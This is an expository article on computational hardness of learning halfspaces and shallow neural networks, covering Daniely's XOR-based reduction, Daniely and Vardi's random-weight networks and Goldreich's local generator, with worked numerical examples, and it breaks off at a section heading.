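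Each constraint is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination finds an assignment that satisfies all of them if there is one. Now suppose that the best assignment violates 1% of the constraints. Elimination needs about $n$ equations that are all correct, and $n$ equations picked at random are all correct with probability $0.99^n$. That is about 1 in 23,000 for $n=1{,}000$ and about $2\times10^{-44}$ for $n=10{,}000$. Daniely therefore assumes:

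> There are constants $c>0$ and $\eta<\frac12$ such that, for every $K$, no efficient algorithm can distinguish random $K$-XOR formulas from those in which some assignment satisfies at least a fraction $1-\eta$ of the constraints, when both have $n$ variables and $n^{c\sqrt K\log K}$ constraints.

The algorithm must succeed in the same sense as in the RSAT assumption. The best algorithms Daniely knew of needed about $n^{K/2}$ constraints, which is far more when $K$ is large.

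### From XOR constraints to a halfspace

As in the proof from random $K$-SAT, the constraints become inputs and each assignment $\psi$ becomes a function that labels them. Here the label is the product of the literals under $\psi$. At first every label in the sample is 1, and the reduction has to make the labels random. This is simpler than the bundling for $K$-SAT, because negating one literal of an XOR constraint flips the sign of the product under every assignment. For each constraint, independently with probability 1/2, the reduction negates the first literal and changes the label to −1. Each assignment still errs on exactly as many examples as before, and if the formula was random, the labels are now independent of the inputs.

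The labelling function still has to be expressed as a halfspace. Daniely encodes a constraint as $K$ blocks of $n$ coordinates. The $i$-th block is 0 except at the coordinate of the $i$-th literal's variable, which is 1 or −1. The inner product of this block with $\psi$ is the literal's value $z_i$, so each $z_i$ is a linear function of the input. The XOR is the polynomial $z_1z_2\cdots z_K$. As with the pairwise products in earlier examples, a halfspace can compute the sign of a polynomial of degree $d$ if the input includes all products of up to $d$ coordinates.

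But there are about $n^d$ such products, and the sample must be much larger than the dimension. In a simpler version of the theorem, which Daniely proves first, the formula has $n^{K/4}$ constraints and the best assignment violates at most 1% of them. A polynomial of degree $K$ would give the inputs more coordinates than there are examples, so a halfspace could fit any labels, even random ones. The proof therefore needs a polynomial of much lower degree that agrees with XOR on most constraints.

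Such a polynomial exists because XOR depends only on the sum of the signs. If $k$ of the $K$ signs are −1, the sum is $K-2k$ and the product is $(-1)^k$. For $K=100$, the sum can be any even number from −100 to 100, and a polynomial that is right for all 101 values may need degree 100. But the sum of 100 random signs has a standard deviation of 10 and lies between −30 and 30 about 99.8% of the time. That range contains 31 even numbers, so a polynomial of degree 30 can take the right value at all of them and be wrong on at most about 0.2% of random sign patterns.

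In general, a degree of $\frac12\sqrt K\log K$ is enough, and the error vanishes as $K$ grows. $K=100$ is too small for the proof, because degree 30 gives about $n^{30}$ coordinates but there are only $n^{25}$ constraints. With $K=10{,}000$, a polynomial of degree 300 is wrong about 0.3% of the time, and the $n^{2{,}500}$ constraints exceed the eighth power of the number of coordinates. The theorem about realizable and scattered samples requires the number of constraints to exceed any given power of the number of coordinates, which larger values of $K$ achieve. The full theorem has only $n^{c\sqrt K\log K}$ constraints to start with, so Daniely lowers the degree there to about $\sqrt K(\log K)^{2/3}$.

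This argument assumes that the literals of a typical constraint look like random signs under the hidden assignment $\psi$, which is not true of every formula. If $\psi$ makes all 100 literals of every constraint true, then every sum is 100 and the polynomial may be wrong every time. The reduction therefore first counts, for every small set of literals, how many constraints contain them in given positions, and it answers "not random" if a count is far from what a random formula would give. For example, the literal $v_7$ should occur in a fraction of about $K/(2n)$ of the constraints.

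The test doesn't require knowing $\psi$. Every assignment makes exactly half of all literals true, so if all literals occur about equally often in the first position, the first sign is positive about half the time under every assignment. The same holds for pairs, triples and larger sets of positions, and this balance, up to the degree of the polynomial, keeps the sum small. The product of all $K$ signs can still be 1 in 99% of the constraints, even though any few of the signs are distributed almost like independent fair coin flips.

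If the formula passes the test and $\psi$ violates at most 1% of its constraints, the polynomial adds at most another 1% of errors for large $K$, so some halfspace errs on at most 2% of the examples. To reduce 2% to an arbitrarily small $\eta$, Daniely groups the constraints into bundles and uses the majority of their XORs. Even if $\psi$ satisfies only 70% of the constraints, it violates most of a random bundle of 101 with probability at most $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%, by Hoeffding's inequality. Where the polynomials for the single constraints are correct, they equal 1 or −1, so the sign of their sum is the majority. Adding them doesn't raise the degree, but $K$ has to be large enough for all of them to be correct in almost every bundle.

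### What the theorem rules out

Several earlier results showed that agnostic learning of halfspaces is hard, under assumptions about lattice cryptosystems, noisy parities or random $K$-SAT. But they ruled out only efficient algorithms that match the best halfspace up to an arbitrarily small $\varepsilon$. As Daniely points out, they did not rule out an efficient learner that errs 1.001 times as often as the best halfspace. The 2016 theorem rules out every constant factor. For instance, an efficient learner with error at most $1{,}000\cdot\text{opt}$ would have error at most 1/4 whenever opt is at most 1/4,000, which is impossible under the theorem.

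A stronger assumption, in which $K$ may grow like a power of $\log n$, implies hardness even when opt is as small as $2^{-(\log n)^{1-\nu}}$, for any constant $\nu>0$. This bound tends to zero more slowly than any power $n^{-c}$ with $c>0$. The best efficient algorithm that Daniely cites, by Kearns and Li, beats guessing only when opt is at most about $(\log n)/n$. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) reaches nearly the same conclusion by assuming that approximating short lattice vectors is hard in the worst case, so the result no longer depends on assumptions about random formulas alone.

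The difficulty depends more on which labels are wrong than on how many. If each label is flipped independently with the same probability, efficient algorithms approach the best possible accuracy on any input distribution. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) credits the first such algorithm to Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala. In the hard examples, by contrast, the halfspace is wrong where the hidden assignment violates a constraint or the polynomial differs from XOR, and nothing ensures that these errors average out.

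Learning remains just as hard without enormous weights or inputs extremely close to the boundary. Daniely proves this with a large-margin version of the theorem, in which some weight vector $w$ satisfies $y\langle w,x\rangle>1$ on all but a fraction $\eta$ of the examples, and the absolute values of its weights add up to at most a polynomial in $n$.

For statistical-query (SQ) algorithms, which see only approximate averages over the data, the large-margin result holds without any assumption. The proof replaces the random formula with the problem of learning the XOR of $K$ unknown bits among $n$ uniformly random ones. Earlier work had shown that no SQ algorithm solves this problem with $n^{o(K)}$ queries of accuracy $n^{-o(K)}$. The same low-degree polynomial turns the XOR into a halfspace with few errors, and any query about the new examples translates into a query about the original ones.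 Such algorithms therefore can't do noticeably better than guessing, even when opt is $2^{-(\log n)^{1-\nu}}$.

### How much depends on the inputs

The hard inputs are long lists of products of sparse vectors, and the proof uses their structure throughout. No efficient algorithm achieves an error within a constant factor of $\text{opt}$ on arbitrary inputs, but Daniely (2014), in *A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces*, had already given an algorithm that does so for inputs drawn uniformly from a sphere in $d$ dimensions. For every constant $\mu>0$, it runs in polynomial time and achieves an error of at most $(1+\mu)\,\text{opt}+\varepsilon$.

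The algorithm first uses a method of Awasthi, Balcan and Long to find a rough halfspace whose error is at most a constant times opt. The best halfspace must then be at a small angle to the rough one, and on the sphere nearly all the disagreement between two such halfspaces is near their boundaries. The algorithm therefore keeps the rough halfspace's predictions outside a narrow strip around its boundary and fits a polynomial to the examples inside the strip. The running time is about $d^{\log^3(1/\mu)/\mu^2}$, so the exponent grows quickly as $\mu$ shrinks.

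Reaching $\text{opt}+\varepsilon$ is harder. The usual method is polynomial regression, which finds the polynomial $P$ with the smallest average $|P(x)-y|$ and predicts 1 wherever $P$ exceeds a suitable threshold. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, 2026) describes it as still practically the only efficient method. For halfspaces and Gaussian inputs, the polynomial needs degree about $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the running time is $n^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. This is polynomial for any fixed $\varepsilon$, but the exponent is already of order 100 for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Polynomial regression is improper, meaning that the predictor it returns need not be a halfspace. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (Tikhonov and Vasilyan, 2026) gives a learner that does return a halfspace, with a similar dependence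 on the dimension.

There is good evidence that the exponent can't be much smaller. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, cut space into parallel stripes perpendicular to a secret vector $s$ and label them alternately 1 and −1. If the LWE problem takes nearly exponential time, no efficient algorithm can tell these labels from coin flips on Gaussian inputs. Yet some halfspace with its boundary parallel to the stripes beats guessing by an amount of order $1/\|s\|$, about the probability that an input falls in a given stripe. A learner that came close enough to the best halfspace would detect this advantage and so solve LWE. Under this assumption, then, no polynomial-time learner reaches $\text{opt}+\varepsilon$ if $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/(\log n)^{1/2+c}$ for some $c>0$. Huang and Juba (2026),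 in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extended this to halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin.

This hardness is much milder than in the distribution-free case. In the stripes example, even the best halfspace is barely better than guessing, so the learner misses only a tiny advantage. In the distribution-free examples, which come from random XOR formulas, the best halfspace is almost perfect.

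With Gaussian inputs, learning is possible even when an adversary tampers with some of the inputs. In *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026), the adversary sees the clean sample and replaces a fraction $\eta$ of the examples with anything. The paper's algorithm still learns a halfspace to error $\eta+\varepsilon$ in time $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Its predictor is randomised, because a deterministic one can't always get below $2\eta$. The clean inputs must still come from a known, well-behaved distribution.

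Another way to weaken the adversary is to add noise to the inputs. In *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Kou and Meka (2025) compare the learner's error with the lowest error any halfspace achieves after random bits of the input are flipped. A halfspace no longer counts as good if these flips make it inaccurate. This makes efficient learning possible under some conditions on the input distribution.

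Similar results hold for a single ReLU neuron under the square loss. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that, with Gaussian inputs, reaching a loss of $\text{opt}+\varepsilon$ takes more than polynomial time when $\varepsilon$ shrinks slightly faster than $1/\log^2 n$, again assuming LWE. A constant-factor approximation is possible in polynomial time, and Guo and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals*, gave the first such algorithm for a ReLU with any bias, with a loss of $O(\text{opt})+\varepsilon$.

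They also proved that no efficient algorithm can do this if it uses only correlations between the labels and functions of the input, as many forms of gradient descent do. The difficulty arises when the bias is very negative, so the neuron is active only on rare inputs far from the origin. Suppose the labels on the other side of the origin all have a small positive value instead of 0. This adds little to the loss, which depends on the square of that value. But the correlation depends on the value itself, so the many slightly wrong labels can outweigh the few informative ones and push gradient descent in the wrong direction. The new algorithm first finds a rough direction using only examples with large labels, then improves it with a reweighted form of gradient descent.

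*Robustly Learning Monotone Single-Index Models* (2025) extends the constant-factor guarantee to a broad class of neurons with increasing activations, again for Gaussian inputs. For halfspaces and ReLUs with arbitrary bias, every efficient constant-factor algorithm known at the time relied on Gaussian inputs.

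## Random weights, with inputs chosen after the weights

Gaussian inputs make a single neuron with imperfect labels much easier to learn. In their 2020 paper, Daniely and Vardi studied whether random weights similarly help with networks that have a hidden layer. They drew the first-layer weights at random instead of choosing them to encode a satisfying assignment. Under the RSAT assumption, they proved that these networks are still hard to learn, even improperly, if an adversary can choose the input distribution after seeing the weights.

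### The setting

The target network is the function $h_W$ from the first section, which adds up $m$ ReLU neurons with second-layer weights of 1 and clips the sum to $[0,1]$. Each column of the $n \times m$ matrix $W$ holds the weights of one hidden neuron. The main theorems are about networks with roughly $\log^2 n$ hidden neurons, which is about 190 when $n$ is a million.

The choices come in this order:

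1. A random draw from a fixed distribution, such as independent Gaussians, determines $W$.
2. The adversary looks at $W$ and picks any distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over the inputs.
3. The learner receives examples $(x,h_W(x))$ with $x$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, but never sees $W$ itself. In polynomial time, it must return a predictor with a square loss of at most 1/10 on $\mathcal{D}$.

The learner must succeed with probability at least 3/4 over the draw of $W$ and its own randomness. This task is easier than standard PAC learning, so a proof that the learner fails is a stronger result.

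The theorem has to be about a random network rather than a particular one. Shamir (2016), in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, points out that no network fixed in advance can be hard for every algorithm to learn, because some algorithm ignores the data and returns that network.

### Which weights the theorems cover

Daniely and Vardi treat both fully connected and convolutional first layers. A convolutional layer cuts the input into patches, and every hidden neuron applies the same weights, called the filter, to its own patch. Here the patches don't overlap. If the filter has $t$ weights, the network is

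$$h_w(x)=\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n/t}\max\{0,\langle w,x^{(i)}\rangle\}\Big]_{[0,1]},$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th patch.

Each theorem also bounds the Euclidean norm of the inputs the adversary needs. This bound is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights, since doubling all the weights and halving all the inputs leaves every label unchanged. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is any small positive constant and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. All the networks have about $\log^2 n$ hidden neurons.

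| First layer | Distribution of the weights | Inputs have norm at most |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$ | $n^\varepsilon/\sigma$ |
| Fully connected | Independent and uniform on $[-r,r]$ | $n^\varepsilon/r$ |
| Fully connected | Independent, $r$ or $-r$ with equal probability | $n^\varepsilon/r$ |
| Fully connected | Each neuron's weights Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ | $n^\varepsilon/\sqrt\lambda$ |
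| Fully connected | Each neuron's weights uniform on a sphere of radius $r$ | order of $n^{3/2}\log^4 n/r$ |
| Convolutional | Filter of independent Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$ | $n\log n/\sigma$ |
| Convolutional | Filter independent and uniform on $[-r,r]$ | $n\log n/r$ |
| Convolutional | Filter of independent entries $r$ or $-r$ | $\log^2 n/r$ |
| Convolutional | Filter Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ | $n\log n/\sqrt\lambda$ |
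| Convolutional | Filter uniform on a sphere of radius $r$ | $\sqrt n\log n/r$ |

The first three rows are special cases of one theorem. It applies to independent weights from any distribution that is symmetric around zero and has tails at least as thin as a Gaussian's.

### Hard networks with weights of 1 and −1

The proof begins with convolutional networks whose filter contains only 1s and −1s. To show that these are hard to learn, Daniely and Vardi reuse the bundles of clauses from the proof for DNFs, in which a bundle is labeled 1 if the hidden assignment $\psi$ makes at least one of its clauses false. In that proof, each hidden neuron had its own pattern of 0s and 1s as weights. Here they encode the bundles differently, so that the assignment becomes a filter that all the neurons share.

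Each patch of the input encodes one clause of $K$ literals. It has a coordinate for every variable, which is −1 if the clause contains the variable, 1 if it contains the negated variable, and 0 if it contains neither. The last coordinate is always $-(K-1)$. The filter is the assignment $\psi$, written with 1 for true and −1 for false, followed by a 1.

For example, take $K=3$, four variables and the clause $v_1\vee\bar v_2\vee v_4$. Its patch is $(-1,1,0,-1,-2)$. If $v_1$ and $v_4$ are false and the other two variables are true, all three literals are false. The filter is then $(-1,1,1,-1,1)$, and the weighted sum is $1+1+0+1-2=1$. If $v_1$ were true, the sum would be $-1+1+0+1-2=-1$. In general, a false clause gives exactly 1 and a true clause gives −1 or less, which the ReLU turns into 0. The hidden neurons' outputs therefore add up to the number of false clauses in the bundle, and clipping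 that number at 1 gives the label.

With $N$ variables and $\log^2 N$ clauses in each bundle, each input has $n=(N+1)\log^2 N$ coordinates and a small norm, at most about $K\log N$.

### Turning a fixed filter into random weights

Write the convolutional network as a matrix $W$ with $k=\log^2 N$ columns. The $j$-th column contains the filter in the rows of the $j$-th patch and zeros everywhere else. Now take any invertible matrix $M$, replace $W$ by $MW$, and replace each input $x$ by $x'=(M^\top)^{-1}x$. Then

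$$(MW)^\top x' = W^\top M^\top (M^\top)^{-1}x = W^\top x .$$

Every hidden neuron has the same weighted sum as before, so the new network gives $x'$ the label that the old network gave $x$. Anyone can transform the inputs this way without knowing $W$.

It remains to find a random $M$ for which $MW$ has exactly the desired distribution. This has to work for every filter, because the filter contains the unknown assignment. Daniely and Vardi build $M$ as a $k\times k$ grid of square blocks. Each block has random numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (Despite the many diagonals, $M$ is not a block-diagonal matrix, since the blocks away from the main diagonal are random too.)

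In the product $MW$, the row for position $r$ of patch $b$ and the column for neuron $j$ meet in the entry

$$z^{bj}_r\,w_r,$$

where $z^{bj}_r$ is the $r$-th diagonal number of the block in row $b$ and column $j$ of the grid, and $w_r$ is the $r$-th weight of the filter. Each random number in $M$ thus appears exactly once in $MW$, multiplied by 1 or −1. If the numbers are independent draws from a symmetric distribution, these signs make no difference to their distribution. So the entries of $MW$ are also independent draws from that distribution, whatever the filter is.

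The zeros in $M$ are useful for distributions such as fair coin flips between $r$ and $-r$. If $M$ had random numbers everywhere, each entry of $MW$ would be a sum of many random terms, which would not be distributed like a single coin flip. The filter, however, must not contain zeros, because they would produce zeros in $MW$. The DNF networks from the earlier proof have weights of 0 and 1, so they would not work here.

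### An example with four inputs

Take four input coordinates, two hidden neurons and the filter $(1,-1)$. Each patch has two coordinates, so the hidden neurons calculate $x_1-x_2$ and $x_3-x_4$. Suppose that the random draw gives

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&0\\0&1&0&2\\1&0&1&0\\0&-1&0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad
W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\\0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad
MW=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\-1&-2\\1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

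(The example uses whole numbers because they are easier to follow, though a Gaussian draw would not produce them.) The eight random numbers in $M$ all reappear in $MW$, with the opposite sign in the second and fourth rows. With the filter $(1,1)$, they would all keep their signs. Since a symmetric distribution produces both sets of signs equally often, nobody can infer the filter from $MW$ alone.

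Inverting $M^\top$ gives the new inputs:

$$x'=(x_1-x_3,\;\;x_4-x_2,\;\;2x_3-x_1,\;\;x_4-2x_2).$$

For the input $x=(1,0,0,1)$, the old neurons have sums 1 and −1, so the label is 1. The transformed input is $x'=(1,1,-1,1)$. The first new neuron has weights $(2,-1,1,1)$ and sum $2-1-1+1=1$. The second has weights $(1,-2,1,1)$ and sum $1-2-1+1=-1$, so the label is still 1. For $x=(0,1,0,1)$, both old sums are −1 and the label is 0. Here $x'=(0,0,0,-1)$ and both new sums are also −1, so the label is still 0.

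### Other distributions

The same matrix works for weights on a sphere. The diagonal numbers in each column of blocks now form a uniformly random point on the sphere, and flipping the signs of some of its coordinates does not change its distribution.

This is not true of Gaussians with correlated coordinates. If two weights tend to have the same sign, flipping one makes them tend to have opposite signs. Daniely and Vardi therefore first produce independent standard Gaussians, then apply a second, fixed matrix that gives them the required covariance. They adjust the inputs again to compensate. If some direction has a very small variance $\lambda$, this second adjustment can lengthen the inputs by a factor of up to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, as the table shows.

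For random convolutional filters, the same small matrix transforms every patch. With independent symmetric weights, the transformation multiplies the filter by random numbers coordinate by coordinate and divides each patch by the same numbers. For example, the numbers 0.5 and 2 turn the filter $(1,-1)$ into $(0.5,-2)$ and the patch $(3,1)$ into $(6,0.5)$, and the weighted sum is 2 in both cases. For filters on a sphere, a random rotation is enough, because all filters of 1s and −1s with the same number of weights have the same norm.

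### From a learner to a test for random formulas

The rest of the proof uses a learner to tell realizable samples from scattered ones, as before. Suppose an efficient algorithm learns these random networks from at most $s$ examples. To test a formula, the reduction takes $9s+n$ labelled bundles, draws $M$, transforms all the inputs and runs the learner on examples drawn at random from the transformed sample.

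If the labels come from a satisfying assignment, they match the outputs of the network $MW$, whose weights have the right distribution. An adversary might choose the uniform distribution over the transformed bundles, so the learner must achieve a loss of at most 1/10 on it with probability at least 3/4.

If the labels are coin flips, the learner has seen less than one ninth of them and gets about half of the rest wrong, at a cost of at least 1/4 each. Its loss on the whole sample is therefore at least about

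$$\tfrac89\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac19,$$

which is more than 1/10. An efficient learner would therefore contradict RSAT.

### Why the inputs have to come second

The matrix $M$ enters both the weights $MW$ and the inputs $(M^\top)^{-1}x$, so the two depend on each other. For any given formula and satisfying assignment, an adversary who sees the drawn weights can reconstruct $M$. In the example, this only requires restoring the signs in the second and fourth rows of $MW$. The adversary can then calculate the hard inputs for these weights.

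On every resulting input, each hidden neuron's weighted sum is 1 or a negative odd number, even though its weights may be Gaussian. If a nonzero input is fixed before Gaussian weights are drawn, the probability that a weighted sum is exactly a whole number is zero. The proof therefore does not apply to inputs chosen before the weights. For such inputs, Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023) reach the opposite conclusion for networks of constant depth in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*.

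The proof also implies that random networks are hard to learn in this setting even for a learner that knows all the first-layer weights except for their signs, which is slightly stronger than the theorem. Whoever runs the test has drawn $M$ and therefore knows the absolute value of every weight in $MW$, and the argument still holds if they give these values to the learner.

The paper's NeurIPS reviewers disagreed about how much this adversary matters. One found the free choice of inputs too strong an assumption and impractical. Another liked the result but read it as evidence that the hardness comes more from worst-case inputs than from worst-case weights. Daniely and Vardi replied that PAC learning always allows an arbitrary input distribution, and that their result shows where to look for efficient algorithms, since assumptions about the weights alone are not enough. The meta-review recommended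 acceptance but called the reply only partially satisfactory on this point. The second reviewer's reading fits the proof well, since the random weights encode nothing about the formula without the inputs chosen to match them.

### Properties that most networks share

If random networks are hard, properties that nearly all of them share cannot make learning easy. Daniely and Vardi call a property natural if it holds with high probability for weights from one of the distributions above. Their corollary is:

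> Suppose a property holds with probability at least 9/10 for a random weight matrix. Then, under RSAT, no efficient algorithm can learn, on every input distribution, the class of all networks $h_W$ whose weights have this property.

This follows because an algorithm that could learn the class with probability 9/10 would succeed on a random network with probability at least $0.9\cdot0.9=0.81$, which is more than the 3/4 that the theorem rules out.

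A Gaussian matrix with a million rows and 190 columns has almost orthogonal columns of almost equal length, and its largest singular value is typically only about 3% greater than its smallest. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) lists several efficient algorithms for depth-2 networks that rely on conditions of this kind, such as a bounded ratio between these singular values. Those algorithms also restrict the inputs. By the corollary, some such restriction is necessary, because well-behaved singular values alone don't make efficient learning possible for every input distribution.

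Combining several properties doesn't help either. If ten properties each hold with probability 99%, all ten hold together with probability at least 90%, so the corollary still applies to the combination.

The same argument works with any fixed positive probability in place of 90%, because someone testing a formula can draw a new $M$ whenever the learner fails. Each draw turns the same bundles into examples from a new random network. Suppose a property holds for only 1% of weight matrices and an algorithm learns all networks that have it. After a few hundred draws, the algorithm would almost certainly have been run on such a network and reached a low loss. On coin-flip labels it would fail every time, provided the sample is somewhat larger. A property that makes learning efficient on all input distributions must therefore become rarer among random networks as $n$ grows. Daniely and Vardi suggest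 looking for such "unnatural" properties as one way to a positive result.

### How long the inputs are

The paper's first open question is whether the hard inputs could be shorter. Their length depends on how close $M$ is to singular. In the example, $M^\top$ mixes the first coordinate only with the third, and the second only with the fourth. In general, $M$ splits into $N+1$ separate random matrices of size $k\times k$, one for each position within a patch, and the inputs become very long if any of these is nearly singular.

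With two hidden neurons and weights of 1 and −1, each of the small matrices is singular with probability 1/2, so the construction often fails. Failure is very unlikely with $\log^2N$ neurons. By a theorem of Mark Rudelson and Roman Vershynin, the smallest singular value of a random $k\times k$ matrix with suitable independent entries of variance 1 is below $\delta/\sqrt k$ with probability at most $C\delta+c^k$, for constants $C$ and $c<1$. Choosing $\delta=1/(N\log N)$ makes it unlikely that any of the $N+1$ matrices has a singular value below this bound. The transformation then lengthens the inputs by a factor of at most about $N\log^2N/\sigma$.

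This gives inputs with a norm of up to $n\log^2n/\sigma$, far more than the $n^\varepsilon/\sigma$ in the table. Daniely and Vardi reduce the norm relative to the dimension by padding the inputs with zeros. Suppose the inputs have $p$ coordinates and a norm of $p/\sigma$, up to logarithmic factors. Appending zeros until there are $n=p^{10}$ coordinates leaves the norm unchanged, but it is now only slightly more than $n^{1/10}/\sigma$. The weights for the added coordinates can come from the same distribution, since they only multiply zeros.

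Weights on a sphere are not independent, and the theorem for fully connected networks with such weights does not use padding, so its bound on the norm of the inputs is much larger. On a sphere of radius 1, a typical weight is about $1/\sqrt n$, and the inputs may have a norm of order $n^{3/2}\log^4n$. For independent Gaussian weights of the same typical size, a norm of $n^{1/2+\varepsilon}$ is enough.

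The natural scale for comparing these bounds is $\sqrt n$, the norm of an input whose $n$ coordinates are all around 1. Standard (Xavier) initialisation gives a neuron with $n$ inputs independent Gaussian weights of variance $1/n$, so its weighted sum is around 1 on such inputs. With these weights, the theorem for fully connected networks requires inputs of norm up to $n^{1/2+\varepsilon}$, slightly more than $\sqrt n$.

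Convolutional networks can get down to $\sqrt n$ if they have many more hidden neurons. If the filter has $t=n^{1/c}$ weights of variance $1/t$, inputs of norm at most

$$n^{3/c}\sqrt t=n^{7/(2c)}$$

suffice, which equals $\sqrt n$ for $c=7$. With ten million inputs, this would mean a filter of ten weights and a million hidden neurons, although the theorem only makes a statement about the limit of large $n$.

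These inputs have an ordinary length but don't look like ordinary data, because the padding makes nearly all their coordinates zero. For $c=7$, fewer than $n^{2/7}$ of the $n$ coordinates can be nonzero, and in the fully connected case with $\varepsilon=0.2$, at most $n^{0.1}$ can be. A bound on the norm therefore weakens the adversary less than it may seem to.

### The clipping and the architecture

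The second open question is whether clipping the output is necessary. The proof needs clipping so that it can label fresh random bundles 1. Such a bundle almost certainly contains a false clause, but a network without clipping would output the exact number of false clauses, and whoever constructs the sample cannot compute that number without knowing the assignment.

Other features of the architecture matter less. The theorems extend to any number of hidden neurons that grows faster than $\log n$. The second-layer weights also don't all have to be 1. NeurIPS reviewers had objected that this choice makes the network unnatural, and Daniely and Vardi replied that other fixed values or random ones work too. Positive weights work because one can scale up the inputs until every false clause contributes at least 1 to the sum, and the clipping removes the excess. This argument fails for a negative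 weight, because a false clause would then lower the sum. For convolutional networks, one can also replace the clipped sum by the maximum of the hidden neurons' outputs. On the hard inputs these outputs are all 0 or 1, so the maximum and the clipped sum agree.

Symmetry is a more serious restriction, because the proof uses random signs to hide the filter and so doesn't cover weights that are all positive or have a nonzero mean. Daniely and Vardi also left other architectures, such as deeper networks, to future work.

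A year later, Daniely and Vardi proved hardness for depth-2 networks that have no activation at the output and whose number of hidden neurons may grow arbitrarily slowly. In that proof, however, the adversary chooses the weights as well as the inputs. They note that their 2021 results imply virtually all earlier hardness results for improper learning, but not the one for random weights.

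## Gaussian or uniform inputs, with weights chosen by an adversary

In the proof for random networks, the adversary sees the weights and then builds inputs to match them. In 2021 Daniely and Vardi proved that depth-3 networks are still hard to learn when the adversary controls only the weights. The inputs in their setting come from a standard distribution that the learner knows in advance, such as a Gaussian or fair coin flips.

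Random $K$-SAT is a poor starting point for such a proof. A satisfiable formula can consist of any clauses that its hidden assignment makes true, so inputs built from it may depend on the secret in uncontrolled ways. Daniely and Vardi needed a problem in which the inputs have the same distribution whatever the secret is, and they found one in a very simple kind of pseudorandom generator.

### Goldreich's generator

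A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from coin flips. Oded Goldreich proposed a candidate in 2000. It uses a seed $x$ of $n$ bits, a function $P$, called the predicate, that maps $k$ bits to one, and $m$ random hyperedges, each an ordered list of $k$ different positions in the seed. Together the hyperedges form a hypergraph. The $i$-th output bit is $P$ applied to the seed bits at the positions in the $i$-th hyperedge. The hypergraph and the predicate are public, and only the seed is secret. The generator is called local if $k$ is a constant.

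Daniely and Vardi mostly rely on this assumption:

> For every $s>1$, there exist a constant $k$ and a $k$-bit predicate such that no efficient algorithm, given the random hypergraph, can distinguish the generator's $n^s$ output bits from uniformly random bits with advantage greater than 1/3.

The advantage is the difference between the probabilities that the algorithm answers "generator" in the two cases. Cryptographers usually require it to be negligible, so this assumption is weaker than theirs. As with RSAT, we may choose $s$ after seeing the learner, and $k$ may grow with $s$.

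For their results on networks of constant size, Daniely and Vardi also need to know the predicate. They use XOR-MAJ, which splits its bits into two groups and takes the exclusive-or of all the bits in one group and the majority of the other:

> There is a constant $\alpha$ such that, for every $s>1$, XOR-MAJ gives a generator as above if its XOR part has $\lceil\alpha s\rceil$ bits and its majority part has a suitable constant number of bits.

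Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett proposed this predicate and conjectured that $\alpha=5$ is enough. According to *Improved Search-to-Decision Reduction for Random Local Functions* (2025), they had first shown that a similar predicate, with "and" in place of the majority, fails once the output has about $n^{2.01}$ bits. The choice of hypergraph also matters. *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) constructs hypergraphs that spread out well over the seed but on which the output of XOR-MAJ is easy to tell from coin flips.

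### A small example

Take $n=5$, hyperedges of size 3, the seed $x=(1,0,1,1,0)$ and the predicate $P(a,b,c)=a\oplus(b\wedge c)$, where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or. This generator is much too simple to be secure, but it shows how the proof works.

Each hyperedge becomes an input vector with three slices of five bits. The $j$-th slice has a 0 at the position given by the hyperedge's $j$-th entry and 1s elsewhere. The output bit becomes the label.

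| Hyperedge | Seed bits it names | Label | Input vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 3) | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 11101 10111 11011 |
| (2, 1, 5) | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 10111 01111 11110 |
| (5, 1, 3) | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 11110 01111 11011 |

Like the hidden assignment in the RSAT proof, the seed enters only the function that produces the labels, which is a DNF. The predicate is 1 for four patterns of bits, namely 100, 101, 110 and 011, and the DNF has a term for each. For 101, the term must check that the first and third named positions hold a 1 in the seed and the second holds a 0. The seed has 0s at positions 2 and 5, so the first and third slices must not have their 0 there. It has 1s at positions 1, 3 and 4, so the second slice must not have its 0 at any of those. If $z_{j,l}$ is the $l$-th bit of the $j$-th slice, the term is

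$$z_{1,2}\wedge z_{1,5}\wedge z_{2,1}\wedge z_{2,3}\wedge z_{2,4}\wedge z_{3,2}\wedge z_{3,5}.$$

All seven bits are 1 for the hyperedge (4, 2, 3), so the label is 1. For (2, 1, 5), the bit $z_{1,2}$ is 0, so the term is false. The other three terms are also false, so the label is 0.

In general there are at most $2^k$ patterns and therefore at most $2^k$ terms. The RSAT proof needed more than $\log n$ terms because it had to bundle clauses to make the labels look like coin flips. The generator's output already does, so this proof doesn't need bundling.

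### How a learner would break the generator

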